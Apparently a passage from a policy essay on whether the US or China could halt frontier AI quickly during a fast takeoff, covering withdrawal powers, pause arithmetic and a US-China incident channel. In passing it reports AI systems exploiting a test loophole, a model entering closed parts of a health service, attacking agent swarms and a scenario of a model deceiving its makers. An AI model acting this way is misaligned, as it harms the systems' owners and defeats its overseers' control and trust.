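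The warning system that Xi called for also seems unfinished. Seventeen months after his speech, the 2026 framework still described a system of monitoring, warning and emergency response as something to build. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre run by the internet regulator, said that month that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards. He also wanted better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and privacy, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on the state broadcaster's site, 央广网.

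### Can China withdraw a frontier model quickly?

Chinese authorities can remove AI products in large numbers. A campaign that began in April 2026 had taken down more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents by early July, according to the state-run site China.org.cn in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026). The faults included missing registrations, poor security checks and weak content filters. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the campaign's next phase had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps by September. These totals do not show how long the regulator took to act on any one product, and none of the reports mentions a frontier model.

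In March 2026 Chinese authorities told state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can operate a computer on its user's behalf, and it had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. The authorities responded quickly to a plausible danger, but they restricted only state agencies and state-owned companies, so the software remained available to everyone else.

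China's closest equivalent to a withdrawal came in July. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's most popular chatbots, would end personalised agents on 15 July, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that the reason given for Doubao was a "product adjustment". The companies had time to prepare, the underlying models stayed online, and no specific order is known.

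How fast China could stop a frontier model is therefore untested. Its regulator controls registration and can remove apps from stores, so it could probably act as fast as the Commerce Department did. It might already have done so in private. Americans knew of the order against Anthropic the same evening because the company announced and criticised it. A Chinese company in the same position might say nothing, so nobody outside could judge whether the government had been right.

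A Chinese order might also achieve less. Many of the country's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on other computers. The 2026 framework acknowledges that nobody can update or repair every copy of such a model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in under five hours because users had no copies and could access it only through servers.

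## Who could act during a short AI takeoff, and what rivals expect

If the American government had taken a few weeks longer to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the delay would probably have done little harm. The same delay might decide the outcome of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Each generation of models then helps to build a stronger one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement.

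A government has less time to respond than the takeoff lasts. Its response window runs from a usable warning to the point when action can no longer change the outcome. If officials recognise a 12-month takeoff in its fourth month and nobody can control the newest models after the tenth, the window is six months.

### Estimates from months to decades

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company could run millions of copies day and night. He thought they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, puts about a year between an AI that programs better than any person and superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

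The main objection is that research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to use it. Good ideas also become harder to find. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought tried to account for such obstacles in a 2025 model. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would produce three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce ten years of progress in that time.

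In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations change slowly and nobody can rush the testing of AI in hospitals or power grids. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect the economy slowly, but it does not rule out a fast takeoff inside one company.

The newest estimates come from people who think the process has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Amodei sees results that outsiders cannot check, and critics have long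 accused his company of hype.

One public measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's figures show this length doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to around 12 hours. At that rate, a government that waits a week faces models that can do tasks 4% longer, rising to 19% longer after a month and nearly three times as long after six months. If a takeoff cut the doubling time to one month, task length would grow 64-fold during a six-month delay.

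### A week, a month or six months

| Window | American executive order | American law | Chinese party directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | Withdraw a model or stop exports, under powers Congress has already granted | Very little, unless leaders already agree on a text | Stop releases by named Chinese companies |
| A month | Cover every large American developer, until a court objects | A short law granting money or broad powers | Move staff and existing chips into one project |
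| Six months | Inspect developers regularly, if the courts accept the legal basis | A narrow law with detailed duties, if both parties want it | Set up a permanent inspection system, but not a new chip industry |

No government has tried most of these measures on AI, so the table relies on how orders and laws have worked elsewhere. Congress took 26 months to pass chip subsidies, and the White House's legislative framework for AI was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. But Congress authorised military force three days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the Patriot Act became law after 45 days, so a shock can produce a law within a month or two. Laws passed that quickly tend to grant broad powers and can be hard to correct. Presidents were still relying on the 2001 authorisation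 two decades later.

Courts limit what a president can do alone. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. A similar order against AI companies might last through a one-month response window but not a six-month one, and a judge could suspend it within days.

Chinese companies have less protection. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators ten days earlier. In July 2021, the party and the cabinet banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which destroyed much of a large industry within months.

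Stopping a takeoff would be harder than stopping a share sale or withdrawing a chatbot, because a company might use the most dangerous model only for its own research. The June order cut off users, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new models. To enforce a halt on training, a government needs people who can see what is running inside the data centres. If it starts hiring them only after the warning, a week or a month may not be enough time.

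### Where the developers are

China could not halt the leading developers however quickly it decided to, because most of them are American and Chinese law does not apply to their data centres in the United States. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026).

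Beijing can apply pressure indirectly. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. But a shortage of these metals would not disable chips that a company has already installed, so it would come too late to influence a takeoff that lasts months. A cyberattack or sabotage might work faster but would risk war.

Germany and Britain, like China, can keep an American model out of their own markets but cannot stop its developer from training the next one. During a takeoff in an American laboratory, autocracies and democracies outside the United States would therefore have similar powers, while the American government could act within hours if it wanted to.

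This could change. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the gap between American and Chinese models is "narrow and fragile". If a Chinese company took the lead, Washington would have to persuade Beijing to stop the company. If the company had already published its model's weights, neither government could recall the copies.

### The argument for central command

The argument that autocracies would do better in a takeoff depends on their power over companies. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders respond to falling behind by merging the research of the country's AI companies under one fictional developer, DeepCent. They put most new chips into a single guarded zone beside a nuclear power station, and DeepCent soon uses about half of the country's AI computing power. The leaders do this without legislative debate, and companies cannot sue to keep their chips.

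China's real policy has some of these features. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Its goals include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2023 the city of Beijing announced measures to pool computing power from several cloud services. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity".

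This is good evidence that the party wants advanced AI and can direct companies towards it, but weaker evidence that it has a single command that could mobilise within weeks. Much of what Johnson describes is local competitions, subsidies and plans with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), so its researchers and chips are still spread across many competitors.

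Pooling computing power also achieves less when a country has little of it. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and partly credits American export controls for the democracies' lead in it. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so pooling half of it yields about 6%. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to give the leading developer most of its competitors' chips, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Aschenbrenner also expected the American government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. Both works assume that a democracy would centralise too once it felt threatened.

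### Who would hear the warning

A ruler can use this power only after learning that something is wrong. During a takeoff, a few engineers would probably know first, when they see a model improving faster than expected or deceiving its testers. If their company has promised the party a breakthrough, they may be as afraid to report bad news to their superiors as Wuhan's doctors were.

Independent evaluators can shorten this route, but China has few of them. According to Thorbecke, an American company, Frontier Security, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test environment. Chinese developers do discuss some problems openly. A paper co-written by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

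The Chinese authorities may also look for the wrong danger. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the threats from AI. ABC News reports that he warned of hostile forces using AI against China's political system, fake videos spreading political rumours, cyberattacks and data leaks. A security service that looks mainly for enemies may be slow to notice when a Chinese model develops a fault on its own.

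But AI companies in democracies also keep their work secret. American companies hide their methods from competitors and use their strongest models privately before releasing them. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments normally learn of such events only when a company discovers and discloses them.

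In *AI 2027*, the public learns that the leading American model may be deceiving its makers only because an employee leaks a memo. California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees who report catastrophic risks, but a military project would remove much of that protection. During the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, even Vice President Truman did not learn the details until he became president in April 1945. If a democracy turned AI research into a secret state programme to gain speed, it could lose the open warnings that are its main advantage over an autocracy.

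### How a belief about speed can prevent a pause

A government's estimate of its rival's speed can affect safety even if the estimate is wrong. Suppose a state is six months ahead of its rival in AI and wants to pause for three months to check that its newest model is safe. It also expects that both sides will eventually have to mobilise their companies, chips and engineers for a national effort, and that its own mobilisation will take four months.

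Suppose a state leads its rival by six months, is considering a three-month pause, and needs four months to mobilise. The lead it expects to keep is its present lead, minus the pause, minus the extra time it needs to mobilise compared with its rival. If it thinks the rival can mobilise in one month, it expects to have no lead left (6 − 3 − (4 − 1) = 0). If it thinks the rival also needs four months, it expects to keep a three-month lead (6 − 3 − (4 − 4) = 3).

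| Length of pause | Lead left if the rival needs 1 month | Lead left if the rival needs 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 6 months | −3 months | 0 |

If the rival needs four months but the leader believes the rival needs only one, the leader may skip a safety check that it had time for. A leader that wrongly thinks an autocracy is slow might pause for three months, expecting to keep half its lead, and lose all of it.

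The calculation assumes that each month of pause shortens the lead by one month, which is true if the rival continues at its usual pace. The lead would shrink more slowly if the rival depends on copying. The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", training their models to imitate American ones. If a pause also delayed new American releases, these developers would have less to copy. If the lead shrank by half a month for each month of pause, a three-month pause against the faster rival would leave a lead of 1.5 months. The lead would shrink faster if the rival stole the leader's newest work and could develop it during the pause.

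China could plausibly mobilise its engineers and existing chips within a month, since a directive could probably transfer them within weeks. A month is not plausible for adding new computing power, because Huawei makes so much less of it than Nvidia. The leader in the example could therefore be right about how fast its rival gives orders and still overestimate how fast that rival catches up.

Americans have overestimated an autocracy in this way before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence officials warned that it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, the intelligence agencies used photographs from the first spy satellites to reduce their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. By then the United States had expanded its own missile programme.

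The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds it common for American policymakers and think tanks to believe that whoever first reaches AGI wins outright. This belief also adds pressure to AI rivalry, because for people who hold it, having no lead is a disaster. In *AI 2027*, officials and executives must decide whether to stop using a model that may be deceiving them while DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending they keep using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

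### The pacing proposal of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law would otherwise forbid such an agreement. He wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones too, provided each side could verify what the other did.

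He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. But he also said the democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If that lead is a matter of months, the calculation above implies that American companies could not gain a year by pausing alone and still stay ahead. They would need China to slow down as well or to fall further behind.

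*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines coordination with China on safety with continued export controls on chips. The November essay also proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The export controls could allow a longer pause by widening the lead over China, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

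Beijing largely replied that way. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up until they too could feel the risks Americans were debating. But China's own safety framework warned the same month that AI had begun to accelerate itself, so Chinese officials were not dismissing the danger.

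Asked on 13 September about slowing down or regulating AI more tightly, Trump also cited the race, saying that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that whoever won "wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, and called losing the American edge a threat to national security. About two weeks after his reply, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was not binding, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

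These replies support the idea that fear of a rival discourages a pause, but they do not show that the fear comes from a belief that autocracies act faster. Trump and Johnson spoke of China catching up, not of how fast its government could mobilise, and politicians who oppose regulation for other reasons can also cite China. The fear also did not stop every slowdown. At the end of November Amodei disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), although no agreement required the company's competitors to wait.

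### A line between Washington and Beijing

The two governments could correct false beliefs by telling each other more. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that their countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Americans kept export controls on chips and chipmaking machines out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate these controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

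Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China calls it an AI dialogue.

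Putting the agreement into practice has taken longer. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that the channel was at first little more than an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should happen after an alert. Without shared criteria, one side might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

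Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but neither side learns from it how close the other is to a takeoff or how quickly it could mobilise.

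An existing crisis line can also fail when leaders do not want to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon called China's defence ministry on a crisis line. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the call. She adds that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that companies and researchers in the two countries exchange information directly.

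The new line also depends on what the people at each end know. Bessent heard about the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards from Amazon's chief executive. He Lifeng could pass on a warning about a Chinese model only after its developer told the government.
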